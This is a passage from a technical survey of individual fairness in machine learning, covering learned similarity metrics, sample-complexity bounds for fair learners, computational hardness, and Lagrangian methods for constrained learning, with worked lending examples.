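
Others estimate a metric from human judgements, and the metric then also applies to people whom nobody has judged. This is usually a Mahalanobis distance, √((x − x′)ᵀK(x − x′)). Its square is the distance from the metric-learning example, with the matrix K in place of A.

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, say that the lack of widely accepted metrics led practitioners to dismiss individual fairness as impractical. Their method FACE starts from groups of examples that people consider comparable, such as first names in a program that screens résumés. They assume that the directions in which comparable examples vary most reflect sensitive attributes, so FACE finds these directions and removes them from the distance.

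The error bound for FACE has a part that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons and a part that does not shrink at all:

b = 1 / (ratio − 1)

The ratio is the smallest variance along the sensitive directions divided by the largest variance from everything else, and the method requires it to be above 1. If it is 5, b is 0.25. For two examples that are 1 apart in the original features, the squared distance may be off by 0.25 and the distance by as much as 0.5, even with unlimited data. This happens because examples that people call comparable may still differ in relevant ways, and FACE removes some of those differences too.

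Their other method, EXPLORE, uses a form of logistic regression to fit K to judgments of whether two examples are comparable. It works better on mixed groups but cannot make full use of large, uniform ones. In tests on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, EXPLORE and the version of FACE that removed 50 directions each eliminated five of seven unwanted associations, such as those between African-American names and unpleasant words.

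People may find it easier to say which of two applicants a third resembles more than to put a number on a distance. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn K from such answers alone and allow for mistakes. In their model, the probability of answering that i is closer to k than to j is

exp(d(i, j)²) / ( exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²) )

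so respondents are nearly always right when the distances are very different and guess when they are equal. The likelihood is not a concave function of the parameters they fit, so gradient ascent could stall. They first compute a rough estimate of K, which is close enough to the truth for gradient steps to converge quickly. After T steps with N people, the error in K is at most of order e^(−T) + 1/N.

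The error shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of people. The analysis assumes that respondents answer a constant fraction of all possible questions, so the number of answers grows as N³. With 1,000 people and 1 per cent of the questions, that is about 10 million answers. The error therefore shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of answers, which is slower than the usual inverse square root.

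A predictor that is approximately metric-fair under a learned metric is also approximately metric-fair under the true one if the learned metric is only slightly wrong everywhere, or very wrong for only a few pairs. Suppose the learned metric is within t of the true one for all but a fraction β of pairs. A predictor that is (α, γ)-fair under the learned metric is then (α + β, γ + t)-fair under the true one, because any pair that breaks the true condition by more than γ + t either breaks the learned condition by more than γ or is one of the badly measured pairs. Olson and colleagues found in experiments that training a predictor to be fair under their estimated metric made it similarly fair under the true one.

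The generalisation theorem also requires the metric to be chosen independently of the sample used to check fairness. If the lender learns the metric on that sample, d is no longer the same for every member of the class, and we must add the complexity of the possible metrics to that of the differences. For squared Mahalanobis distances where K has Frobenius norm at most 1 and no two people are more than 1 apart, this adds 1/√n, or 0.014 with 5,000 pairs. In the example with linear predictors, the term 0.02G becomes 0.048G. Learning the metric on separate data avoids this increase.

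None of these methods determines whose judgements to use. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people generally agree more than they disagree about what is fair. The 43 students' constraints reduced accuracy by widely different amounts, which suggests that this assumption may not hold for predictions of reoffending.

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, consider people who are subject to many decisions, such as pupils who apply to several schools. They require each person's error rate, averaged over the decisions, to be about the same, which involves neither metrics nor judgements of pairs. Their guarantee extends to new people and new decision problems, again with a small fraction of people as exceptions. But it needs many decisions about each person, and our lender makes only one.

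## How many examples does an individually fair learner need, and can it be computed?

For linear predictors and tolerances of 0.1, about 105,000 examples are enough to learn a predictor that is approximately metric-fair and nearly as accurate as any predictor that meets a slightly stricter standard. No efficient way to find that predictor is known, but a fast algorithm can nearly match the accuracy of the best predictor in a smaller set. Perfect fairness can be impossible for any fast algorithm to achieve, even one given the metric.

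### Correct and fair

As before, U(h; γ) is the share of pairs in the population whose predictions differ by more than their distance plus γ, and Û(h; γ) is the same share in a matching of the sample. Rothblum and Yona call a learner probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) if, for every population and every metric, its output ĥ satisfies two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

Fairness: U(ĥ; γ) ≤ α

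Accuracy: L(ĥ) ≤ L(h′) + ε for every h′ in H with U(h′; γ − ε_γ) ≤ α − ε_α

A regulator might set α and γ. The tolerances ε_α and ε_γ determine how much stricter the standard is for the comparators, and the sample size may grow only polynomially as the tolerances shrink. The definition doesn't require any predictor in H to be accurate. Even if one predictor in H labels everyone correctly, it may be unfair under the metric.

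With enough data, a strong PACF learner can compete with predictors that meet a fairness standard arbitrarily close to (α, γ). A relaxed PACF learner competes only with predictors that meet some stricter standard, however large the sample.

### From the ramp to a sample size

The strong learner is constrained ERM with a tightened limit. It minimises the empirical loss subject to

Û(h; γ − 1/G) ≤ α − Δ

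where G is the slope of the ramp from the previous section and Δ is what the ramp bound adds to the share of violations. That bound then gives U(ĥ; γ) ≤ α. For the accuracy condition, the sample limits must be no stricter than the comparators' limits, so we need 1/G ≤ ε_γ and Δ ≤ ε_α. Rothblum and Yona use

Δ = 2G · ( 4R̂ + (4 + 17√ln(4/δ)) / √(m−1) )

where R̂ is the empirical complexity of H on (m−1)/2 points. Setting G = 1/ε_γ and solving Δ ≤ ε_α gives their Theorem 4.1:

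m ≥ ( (8 + 34√ln(4/δ)) / (ε_α·ε_γ − 8R̂) )² + 1

The theorem also requires enough examples to learn H without a fairness constraint. Since R̂ depends on m, the formula has m on both sides. If the complexity on n points is r/√n, we can solve it:

m = ( (8√2·r + 8 + 34√ln(4/δ)) / (ε_α·ε_γ) )² + 1

For the linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, r is 1/2. With ε_α = ε_γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 84.8 and m is about 72 million. Learning the same class to within 0.1 without the fairness constraint takes about 1,400 examples.

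Only 5.7 of the 84.8 comes from the complexity of H. Most of the rest is the estimation error that the proof multiplies by G, and we can avoid it because r is known for linear predictors. We can also use the sharper contraction lemma, with a factor of G. The proof in the paper has 2G, although the paper's introduction states the lemma with G. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) also uses the smaller constant. With the previous section's version of the ramp bound, the output's fairness requires only

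m = ( (4√2·r + ε_γ·√ln(2/δ)) / (ε_α·ε_γ) )²

The numerator is now 3.0, and m is about 91,000. (The printed proof also omits a factor of 2 when it puts the complexity of the ramp losses into the uniform bound. The sharper lemma more than makes up for this, so the stated bound on fairness still holds.) For linear predictors, computing the complexity of the differences directly reduces m further, to about 48,000.

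These tolerances are generous. If α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, and the comparators' limits are half as large, the formula gives about 530 million examples.

### Does the comparator pass?

The accuracy condition needs one more step, which is to show that the comparator, the best predictor that is fair in the population, also satisfies the constraint on the sample. Without slack, sampling error can exclude that predictor, as we saw with constrained ERM. The proof of Theorem 4.1 in the July 2018 preprint omits this step and ends by comparing ĥ with the best predictor that is fair on the sample. Rothblum and Yona include the step in their later proof for linear predictors, so the method itself doesn't have this gap.

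One repair is to apply the ramp bound to the comparator as well. The comparator then loses 1/G in tolerance and Δ in its share of violations, in addition to the loss from the learner's tightening. The combined losses must fit within ε_γ and ε_α, so 1/G and Δ must be halved. This multiplies the printed sample size by 16 and raises the sharper one to about 1.4 million.

We can repair this with far fewer examples by using Hoeffding's inequality for the comparator, as in the previous section. We can then keep G = 1/ε_γ and only need Δ + s ≤ ε_α, where s is the sampling error for one fixed predictor. With δ divided by 4 as before, about 105,000 examples suffice for the complete guarantee.

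| Calculation, with tolerances of 0.1 and δ = 0.05 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 as printed | 72 million |
| Sharper constants, for the output's fairness only | 91,000 |
| Sharper constants, with both tolerances halved to admit the comparator | 1.4 million |
| Sharper constants, with Hoeffding's inequality for the comparator, including accuracy | 105,000 |

Comparators that are perfectly fair in the population need neither repair, because they pass on any sample.

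### Two different rates

Theorem 1.4, in the introduction to the same preprint, gives a different sufficient sample size for strong PACF learning, of order r²·ln(1/δ)/ε′², where ε′ is the smallest of ε, ε_α and ε_γ. Theorem 4.1 has (ε_α·ε_γ)² in the denominator, which is ε′⁴ when the two fairness tolerances equal ε′. Halving all tolerances multiplies the first sample size by 4 and the second by 16. The paper presents Theorem 1.4 as a consequence of its generalisation bound, but that bound also has (ε_α·ε_γ)² in the denominator.

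The faster rate is correct, up to a logarithm, for linear predictors with few features. For these, the previous section counted patterns of violations without needing a ramp. With ten features, counting requires about 46,000 examples for the output's fairness at a tolerance of 0.1 and 6.7 million at 0.01, while the ramp requires 91,000 and 811 million, respectively. But the counting argument replaces r² with the number of features, so it does not prove Theorem 1.4 for classes with many features.

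For those classes, uniform convergence cannot give the faster rate. Suppose all applicants are equal under the metric and 98 per cent of them have the zero vector as their input. The rest belong to 2,000 equally common types, whose inputs are orthogonal unit vectors. Consider the linear predictor that puts a weight of 1/√2000 on each type missing from the sample and 0 on the others. It predicts 0.5 for everyone in the sample and 0.511 for the missing types. In a sample of 100,000 applicants, each type is missing with probability 37 per cent, so about 0.7 per cent of the population gets the higher prediction. The predictor is therefore perfectly fair on the sample, but its predictions differ by more than 0.01 for about 1.5 per cent of pairs in the population.

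To adapt the example to smaller tolerances, we can increase the number of types in proportion to 1/ε_γ² and reduce their combined share of the population in proportion to ε_α. The sample size at which fairness fails to carry over then grows as 1/(ε_γ²·ε_α), or 1/ε′³ if the tolerances are equal. A learner has no particular reason to choose this predictor, so the example does not rule out a learner whose required sample size grows only as 1/ε′².

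Classes without a bound like r/√n can be even harder. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that makes a decision about one person per round, sees only the reward of that decision, and must follow a Lipschitz policy. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best fair policy. With d features and T rounds, the paper proves that fairness makes regret of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) unavoidable, which exceeds √T when d is at least 4. For d = 10, the average regret per round shrinks only as T^(−1/9), so halving it takes 512 times as many rounds.

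### A convex substitute

Constrained ERM for metric-fairness is hard to compute because the set of predictors that pass the check is not convex. For example, suppose the matching has two pairs, all distances are 0, γ = 0.1, and at most half of the pairs may be violations. One predictor assigns 0.8 and 0.2 to the members of the first pair and equal values to those of the second. Another does the same with the pairs swapped. Each has one violation, so both pass. Their average has a difference of 0.3 in both pairs, so it has two violations and fails. A solver moving between two acceptable predictors may therefore pass through unacceptable ones, and Rothblum and Yona know of no efficient way to find the best acceptable predictor.

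They instead limit the average size of the violations, a condition they call ℓ1 metric-fairness:

(1/n) · Σ max( 0, |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′) ) ≤ τ

For linear predictors, each term is a convex function of the weights, so the predictors that satisfy the limit form a convex set. In the example, both scorecards and their average have a mean violation of 0.3. Minimising the absolute loss under this constraint is a convex problem, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

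If the mean violation is at most τ, by Markov's inequality at most a fraction τ/γ of pairs have a violation above γ. Setting τ = αγ therefore guarantees (α, γ)-fairness on the sample.

The drawback is lower accuracy, because τ = αγ also excludes many predictors that are (α, γ)-fair. An (α′, γ′)-fair predictor can have a mean violation as high as about α′ + γ′, since a fraction α′ of pairs may have violations of up to 1 and the rest up to γ′. The learner is only guaranteed to compete with predictors for which α′ + γ′ ≤ αγ. With α = γ = 0.1, the limit on the mean violation is 0.01. A predictor that exceeds the distance by 0.09 for every pair has no violations at γ = 0.1, but its mean violation is nine times the limit. Another that exceeds it by 0.5 for 5 per cent of pairs is also well within the original standard, but its mean violation is 0.025. The benchmark stays this strict however much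 data the learner has, so the algorithm is a relaxed PACF learner.

The published sample size for this algorithm is polynomial, but for α = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it is about 260 trillion examples, even if we only want to compete with perfectly fair predictors. The proof applies Markov's inequality on the sample and then uses the ramp to extend the resulting 0-1 constraint to the population.

We can reverse the order by first bounding the mean violation in the population, then applying Markov's inequality there to get (α, γ)-fairness. Like Jung and colleagues' loss, the mean violation generalizes without a ramp, with an error bound of 4Rₙ(H) plus a sampling term. For the same α, γ and δ, about 2 million examples are enough to compete with every linear predictor whose mean violation in the population is at most 0.005, half the limit. The stricter benchmark still reduces accuracy.

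Many practical methods also use the size of violations. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes some that add a fairness penalty to the training loss and others that adjust the predictions of a trained model. Several methods enforce the Lipschitz condition only between near neighbours. This avoids counting dissimilar pairs but leaves fewer pairs to learn from. If 0.5 per cent of random pairs are neighbours, a matching of 10,000 people has 5,000 pairs, of which only about 25 are neighbours.

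### Steeper predictors

Linear predictors change slowly. If two applicants' scores ⟨w, x⟩ are −1/3 and 1/3, their predicted probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67. A logistic predictor can separate them much more clearly:

h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4ℓ·⟨w, x⟩)), with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ℓ ≤ L

The slope of this curve is at most L. With ℓ = 3, the same two scores give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98.

The ℓ1 constraint is no longer convex for these predictors. For example, suppose ℓ = 10 and the metric treats two applicants as equal. One set of weights gives them scores of 0.1 and 0.5, so both have a probability of at least 0.98. Another gives them −0.5 and −0.1, so both have at most 0.02. Averaging the weights gives scores of −0.2 and 0.2, so the two applicants get nearly opposite predictions.

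Rothblum and Yona get around this with improper learning, which means that the learner may return a predictor from outside the class it competes with. They use the kernel

k(x, x′) = 1 / (1 − ⟨x, x′⟩/2)

The kernel expands into a geometric series, so its features include products of the inputs of every degree. Linear predictors in this feature space can therefore approximate the logistic curve by polynomials, and the ℓ1 constraint on these predictors is convex again. The space has infinitely many dimensions, but the best predictor is always a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the m training examples, so the solver only has to find m weights.

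The approximation requires very large weights. The bound on their squared length is

B = 6L⁴ + exp( 9L·ln(4L/ε*) + 5 )

where ε* is the smallest of ε, ε_α and ε_γ/2. For L = 3 and tolerances of 0.1, B is about 3 × 10⁶⁶, and the sample size in the theorem grows in proportion to B. For a fixed L, the running time and sample size are polynomial in the inverse tolerances, as the theorem states, but the guarantee is of no practical use.

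By the contraction lemma, the Rademacher complexity of the logistic class itself is at most L/√n, so our earlier formula with r = 3 gives about 2.9 million examples for the output's fairness. Constrained ERM could learn from that many, but it would have to solve the non-convex problem. The gap between 2.9 million and 10⁶⁶ comes from making the problem computationally easy to solve. Rothblum and Yona note that an earlier hardness result suggests no refinement of this method can make the dependence on L polynomial.

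### Perfect fairness can be intractable

Rothblum and Yona prove that, if one-way functions exist, perfect fairness can be too hard to compute even for a learner that knows the population exactly. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

In a simplified version of their construction, each applicant has n features, each equal to +1 or −1, and all combinations are equally likely. The first feature is the label, so learning is trivial without a fairness constraint. The metric depends on a published string y of 2n bits and a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches n − 1 random bits into 2n bits that no fast algorithm can tell from truly random ones. To find the distance between two applicants with opposite labels:

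1. Write down n − 1 bits that record which of their other features differ.
2. Feed these bits into the generator.
3. If the output is y, the distance is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

Applicants with the same label are always at distance 1. Now compare two ways of choosing y:

- If y is an output of the generator, every applicant has a hidden counterpart with the opposite label at distance 0. A perfectly fair predictor must give both the same prediction, so its errors on the two add up to 1, and its overall error is exactly 1/2.
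- If y is truly random, the chance that the generator can produce it at all is at most 2^(−n−1). There are then almost certainly no counterparts, and predicting the label from the first feature is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate.

A fast learner can compute the distance between any two applicants, but it cannot tell which of the two ways y was chosen. To be perfectly fair in the first case, it must give up accuracy in both, so its error in the second case is close to 1/2 even though a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. A slow learner could find that rule by checking every pair of possible applicants.

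Approximate metric-fairness makes the problem easy. Even when counterparts exist, a random pair consists of counterparts with probability only about 2^(−n), so predicting from the first feature satisfies the definition for any practical α. This also shows how weak the relaxed definition can be, because every applicant has an exact equal who gets the opposite decision, yet the share of pairs that violate fairness is practically zero.

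Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that the metric is contrived, and they leave open whether perfect fairness is tractable for more natural metrics. Perfect fairness is tractable for a fixed list of people, using Dwork and colleagues' linear program. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) addresses a related problem for such a list: finding the smallest change to a given predictor's outputs that makes them satisfy the pairwise limits. It distinguishes this from guarantees that extend to people outside the list.

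*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* replaces the metric with an auditor, who inspects the learner's decisions each round and tries to identify one pair that it treated unfairly. The paper reduces this problem to ordinary online classification, so existing algorithms can solve it, and the number of violations grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If people arrive independently from one population, the learner also gets PACF-type guarantees. An auditor would not help with the hidden counterparts, though, because a sample of feasible size almost never contains both members of a pair.

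### Sample sizes for subgroups

Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, used these results to ask which groups in two public datasets need more data. They divided the Adult income dataset by race and sex, and a German credit dataset by sex and marital status. They trained a separate logistic regression for each group and multiplied the length of its weight vector by the length of the longest input. This product plays the role of BR, or r, in the bound for linear predictors. They then ranked the groups by the sample size in the generalisation bound, which is proportional to r², and compared this ranking with the groups' actual sizes.

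The groups ranked differently by required sample size than by actual sample size. For example, black men in the Adult data had the highest requirement but the third-largest sample, so Balashankar and Lees recommended collecting more data on them than on white women or white men. The German data contained no single women. Where a group is too small or absent, they argue for human intervention and for individual rather than group definitions of fairness.

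They call the sample sizes "lower bounds", but the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not a necessary one. They used the bound in big-O form, without a constant, so they could rank the groups but not determine whether any group had enough data. A mismatch between the rankings doesn't show this either, because all the groups could have enough data when the rankings disagree, or too little when they agree.

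We can estimate the missing numbers using the constants from the sharper formula. The reported complexities are r/√m, so we can recover r. The logistic curve divides the complexity by 4. The last column uses tolerances of 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Group | Records | r | Examples sufficient for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: black women | 2,129 | 5.2 | 570,000 |
| Adult: white women | 8,642 | 93 | 174 million |
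| Adult: black men | 2,616 | 153 | 471 million |
| Adult: white men | 19,174 | 90 | 162 million |
| German: separated men | 50 | 12.6 | 3.2 million |
| German: separated or married women | 310 | 18.5 | 7.0 million |
| German: single men | 548 | 8.2 | 1.4 million |
| German: married men | 92 | 0.01 | 400 |

(The four Adult groups add up to 32,561, the size of the standard training set, so the groups labelled black seem to include everyone who is not white.)

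No group, including the 19,174 white men, has enough records for the guarantee, but this doesn't prove that the predictors are unfair or that the samples are too small.

The ranking also depends on how Balashankar and Lees trained the models. They chose the penalty on large weights by cross-validation, separately for each group, and a strong penalty makes r small. For married men in the German data, r is about 0.01, so the model's predicted probabilities vary by less than one percentage point. That group appears to need the least data because its model predicts almost the same probability for everyone. The theorem also requires a limit on the weights that does not depend on the sample, but Balashankar and Lees took their limits from the fitted models.

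Even with enough data, a separate guarantee for each group would cover only pairs within that group. It would limit how differently a predictor treats two similar black men, but not how differently it treats a black man and a similar white man.

Balashankar and Lees also repeat the rate from Theorem 1.4 and attribute the smaller sample size to an exponential-time learner that searches all predictors. But Theorem 4.1 covers that kind of learner and gives the slower rate. They quote one true lower bound, which is for learning a predictor that is accurate in k groups at once. For some class of VC dimension d, this requires at least dk(1−δ)/(4ε) examples. With 108 features and four groups, that is 108(1−δ)/ε, but they omit the division by 4 and print 432(1−δ)/ε. The bound concerns accuracy rather than fairness, and it applies to a worst-case class that may not resemble logistic regression on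 census records.

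## What guarantees survive when the constraint is handled by Lagrange multipliers?

A Lagrange multiplier adds a weighted penalty for unfairness to the loss, which turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Uniform convergence still lets the learner estimate the best achievable loss, and a suitable mixture of predictors will roughly satisfy the fairness constraint on new data. A single predictor may violate the constraint however large the sample is, because several predictors can have the same penalized loss for a given multiplier when only some of them are feasible.

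### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

As before, L(h) is the true loss, U(h) the unfairness and c the limit. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of h is

L(h) + λ · (U(h) − c)

The multiplier λ is the amount of loss the Lagrangian adds for each unit of unfairness above c. Let g(λ) be the lowest Lagrangian of any predictor in H. For a feasible predictor, the second term is at most 0, so its Lagrangian is no higher than its loss. Hence, for every λ, g(λ) is at most V(c), the lowest loss of any feasible predictor. The dual problem is to find the λ that maximizes g(λ). The maximum, called the dual value g*, is also at most V(c), and the difference V(c) − g* is the duality gap.

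Suppose a lender has two scorecards. The accurate one has a loss of 0.1 and exceeds the fairness limit by 0.1. The cautious one has a loss of 0.3 and is 0.1 below the limit. Then

g(λ) = the smaller of 0.1 + 0.1λ and 0.3 − 0.1λ

The dual function rises until λ = 1 and then falls, so its maximum is g* = 0.2. Only the cautious scorecard is feasible, so V(c) = 0.3 and the duality gap is 0.1. If the lender picks between the two scorecards at random with equal probability for each applicant, the unfairness is exactly at the limit, so the mixture is feasible, and its loss is 0.2, equal to the dual value.

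Allowing mixtures of predictors does not change g, because the Lagrangian of a mixture is a weighted average of its members' Lagrangians, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Mixtures can lower V(c), however, and under Slater's condition they lower it to g*. The duality gap is therefore the extra loss from requiring a single predictor instead of a mixture.

No value of the multiplier λ gives the mixture a lower Lagrangian than both scorecards. The accurate scorecard has the lowest Lagrangian when λ < 1, the cautious one has the lowest when λ > 1, and they tie at λ = 1. An algorithm that raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise alternates between them. If we stop it at an arbitrary round, it returns the accurate scorecard, which breaks the limit, about half the time. The average over all rounds is close to the even mixture, which is why Agarwal and colleagues' game returns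 a randomised predictor.

Augmented Lagrangian methods close the gap by adding a second penalty. Adding 20 times the squared violation to the accurate scorecard's objective brings its total to 0.3 even at λ = 0, and the dual value rises to 0.3. Rahimi and colleagues point out that one then has to tune the extra penalty, and that the optimisation is prone to ill-conditioning.

### Sampling error in the dual value

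Suppose that every predictor's sample loss is within ε of its true loss, and its sample unfairness is within η of its true unfairness. Then, for every predictor, the sample Lagrangian at multiplier λ is within ε + λη of the true Lagrangian, so their minimums over predictors also differ by at most ε + λη. If the optimal multipliers for the sample and the population are both at most B, the sample dual value is within ε + Bη of the population dual value g*.

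A strictly feasible predictor h₀ with margin ζ limits the multiplier. Its Lagrangian at the optimal λ is at most L(h₀) − λζ, and g* is no higher than that, so

λ ≤ ( L(h₀) − g* ) / ζ

For the two scorecards this gives λ ≤ (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 1, which is the optimal multiplier.

The dual value can be estimated without adding slack to the fairness constraint. Predictors A and B from the earlier example have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and unfairness of 0.05 and 0, and the unfairness limit is 0.05. If sampling error raises A's measured unfairness to 0.056, constrained ERM selects B instead, and the loss rises by 0.4. The best mixture of the two gives B a weight of about 11 per cent, so the loss rises by only 0.043.

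### Constrained PAC learning

Chamon and Ribeiro ask when the dual problem can produce a single good predictor. In their setting, H is a large convex set of functions, such as all continuous ones, and the learner searches a smaller class, such as neural networks of a fixed size. They assume that

- the losses are bounded, convex in the prediction and Lipschitz with constant M, and the main loss is strongly convex
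- the smaller class has finite VC dimension d and contains a function within ν of each member of H, at every input
- some member of the smaller class strictly meets the limits even after we tighten them by Mν, and on every sample some member strictly meets the original limits.

The networks need not be convex in their weights. With a number of examples of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², the theorem states that solving the dual problem on the sample gives a predictor that breaks the limits by at most ε and whose loss exceeds the best in H by at most ε + ε₀, where

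ε₀ = (1 + sum of the multipliers) · Mν

ε₀ comes from two increases in loss. The first arises when the best function in H under the tightened limits is replaced with a network within ν of it. This changes each average by at most Mν, so the network meets the original limits and its loss is at most Mν higher. The second comes from tightening the limits. The multiplier is the rate at which the optimal loss rises as the limit falls, so this increase is at most the multiplier times Mν.

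With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and a multiplier of 8, the residual is 0.09, and more data does not reduce it. A larger network has a smaller ν but usually a larger d, so it needs more examples. *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) had already bounded the error in the dual value by a residual of this form plus a sampling term.

The feasibility guarantee needs a qualification, because a minimiser of the Lagrangian can violate the constraint even at the optimal multiplier. Suppose that every borrower repays, the loss is the squared error, and the lender must keep the average score at or below 0.5. H contains all constant scores from 0 to 1, but the software can only use multiples of 0.2. The best feasible score in H is 0.5. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the scores 0.4 and 0.6 both minimise the Lagrangian over the available scores,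 with a value of 0.26, compared with 0.34 for 0.2 and 0.8. The software may therefore return 0.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.1, and more data cannot break the tie. For non-convex classes, Boero and colleagues (2026) prove only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian has the guarantee, with an additional error term.

Chamon and Ribeiro's algorithm alternates between minimising the Lagrangian and adjusting the multipliers. They emphasise that their convergence theorem applies to the final predictor and not to a mixture. But the theorem bounds only the value of the Lagrangian. At λ = 1 this value is 0.2 for both scorecards, so we cannot tell from it whether the algorithm has returned a feasible predictor.

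In practice the method can still work well. In one experiment, a small network was trained to predict whether people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000. Without a constraint, reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8 per cent of the test set. When the network was required to make similar predictions for each person under either gender, the reversal changed the prediction for less than 1 per cent. The people with the largest multipliers, for whom the constraint was hardest to satisfy, were more often non-white, married or born outside the United States than the rest.

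### Rich enough for duality, small enough to generalise

Chamon and Ribeiro's residual arises because the same class must be small enough to generalise and, when the losses are not convex, rich enough for duality. Rahimi and colleagues describe this conflict in an August 2026 paper.

These rich classes are decomposable: for any two predictors and any set of applicants, the class also contains the predictor that uses the first on that set and the second elsewhere. If no single input has positive probability, splitting the applicants in this way can replace randomisation. A lender with the two scorecards could use the accurate one for a suitably chosen half of the applicants and the cautious one for the rest. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that some such split gives a loss of 0.2 and unfairness exactly at the limit, so the duality gap disappears without randomisation.

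A class that can switch between approving and rejecting on any set of applicants can match any string of random signs on distinct inputs, so uniform convergence fails.

The paper's remedy is to use different classes for the population problem and for learning. The population problem uses all functions generated by a kernel such as the Gaussian. These functions can approximate any member of a decomposable class on average, which the paper shows is enough to remove the duality gap. With n examples, the learner searches only the functions of norm at most Qₙ, whose complexity is at most Qₙ/√n for the Gaussian kernel. If Qₙ = n^(1/4), then with 10,000 examples the norm limit is 10 and the complexity is at most 0.1. With 100 million, the limit is 100 and the complexity is at most 0.01. As n grows, the learner can eventually reach every function in the kernel class, while the complexity still tends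 to zero.

For bounded Lipschitz losses and under Slater's condition, they prove that the sample dual value converges to the true constrained optimum, with no residual. Under a further condition on how well functions of limited norm approximate the optimum, the required sample size grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no sample size can work for all populations when the class is this rich. The Lipschitz assumption excludes approval rates, although such measures motivate their work, so a lender would have to replace the cut-off with a ramp or a logistic curve.

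Feasibility is harder to guarantee than the optimal value. At the optimal multiplier, each slope of the dual function is an average of the constraint values of predictors that tie for the minimum of the Lagrangian, and there may be no single predictor with that value. Rahimi and colleagues define the closure–realization gap as the largest distance from any such slope to the nearest constraint value of a minimiser. For the two scorecards, the slopes at λ = 1 range from −0.1 to 0.1, but the only constraint values are −0.1 and 0.1. The slope farthest from both is 0, so the gap is 0.1.

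With enough data, the learner's violation is at most this gap plus ε. If the losses are at most M in size, its excess loss is at most 4M/ζ times the gap, plus ε. With M = 1 and a margin ζ of 0.05, that factor is 80, so a gap of 0.01 allows an excess loss of 0.8.

The duality gap is zero if the dual function has a single slope at the optimum. Rahimi and colleagues give an example in which a lender minimises squared error for everyone while capping it for a subgroup. With logistic predictions, this problem is not convex in the scores, but the gap is still zero under smoothness and overlap conditions. In another example, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel plus constants, the gap is 1/4. Two functions minimise the Lagrangian equally well, and a learner that returns the infeasible one exceeds the limit by 1/4 even with unlimited data. Functions in a decomposable class could switch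 abruptly between the two, but a smooth function of limited norm cannot.

The feasibility result also assumes that the learner's minimisers approach those of the population. The paper's general test for this condition works only when the minimiser is unique, and in that case the gap is zero anyway. For logistic predictions, the test's rate becomes informative, by the paper's estimate, only at a sample size doubly exponential in the size of the scores.

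### Constraints at every point

An average constraint lets good treatment of some applicants offset bad treatment of others. Boero and colleagues instead require the limit to hold for almost every example. For instance, changing an applicant's recorded gender must not change the prediction by more than c.

The best feasible predictor always satisfies such a constraint on the sample, but the sample may omit the people for whom predictors with lower loss violate it. The village discussed earlier is home to 1 applicant in 10,000, so about 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 include no one from it. Suppose that one predictor has a loss of 0.1 but exceeds the limit by 0.5 for villagers, and the only other has a loss of 0.3 and exactly meets the limit for everyone. The constrained optimum is 0.3, but a learner whose sample misses the village returns the first predictor, whose loss is 0.2 below the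 optimum. With a larger sample, this failure is just as likely if the village is small enough, even though uniform convergence is easy for a class of two predictors.

Boero and colleagues count a loss this far below the optimum as a failure. They show that uniform convergence alone does not guarantee a rate that holds for every distribution.

Boero and colleagues analyse the problem with a separate multiplier λ(z) for each possible example z. In the village example, the penalty must add at least 0.2 to the first predictor's loss to stop the learner from choosing it. Villagers contribute 0.0001 × 0.5 × λ to the penalty, so their multiplier has to be at least 4,000. A large multiplier indicates people who are rare but strongly affect the optimal loss. They prove that the learner can estimate the dual value if the optimal multipliers are bounded.

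When the multipliers are not bounded, the learner can clip them at some Γ. If each multiplier can take any value from 0 to Γ, the penalty is largest when the multipliers are Γ wherever a predictor breaks the limit and 0 elsewhere. For convex problems, clipping is therefore the same as adding Γ times the average violation to the loss. By the contraction lemma, the complexity of this penalty is at most Γ times that of the violations, and the error in the dual value has the form ε + Γη. If ε and η are both 0.034, as for linear scores with 10,000 loans, this error is 0.07 at Γ = 1 but 3.4 at Γ = 100. Clipping improves generalisation by relaxing the constraint for people like the villagers. Even at Γ = 100, breaking the limit for them adds only 0.005 to the first predictor's loss, so the learner still chooses that predictor.

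*Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) trains a second model to calculate the multiplier from the example, which lets it assign multipliers to new people too. This adds a term to the error in the dual value for how closely the second model approximates the optimal multipliers. For convex classes, the bound on the average violation grows with the square root of the error in the dual value. With squared loss on [0,1], a combined error of 0.01 guarantees only an average violation of at most about 0.2.

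### Choosing the multipliers on separate data

Woodworth and colleagues used sample splitting to enforce equalised odds. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to any constraint on averages. The algorithm fits the predictor on a training half of the data and adjusts the Lagrange multipliers according to constraint violations on a validation half.

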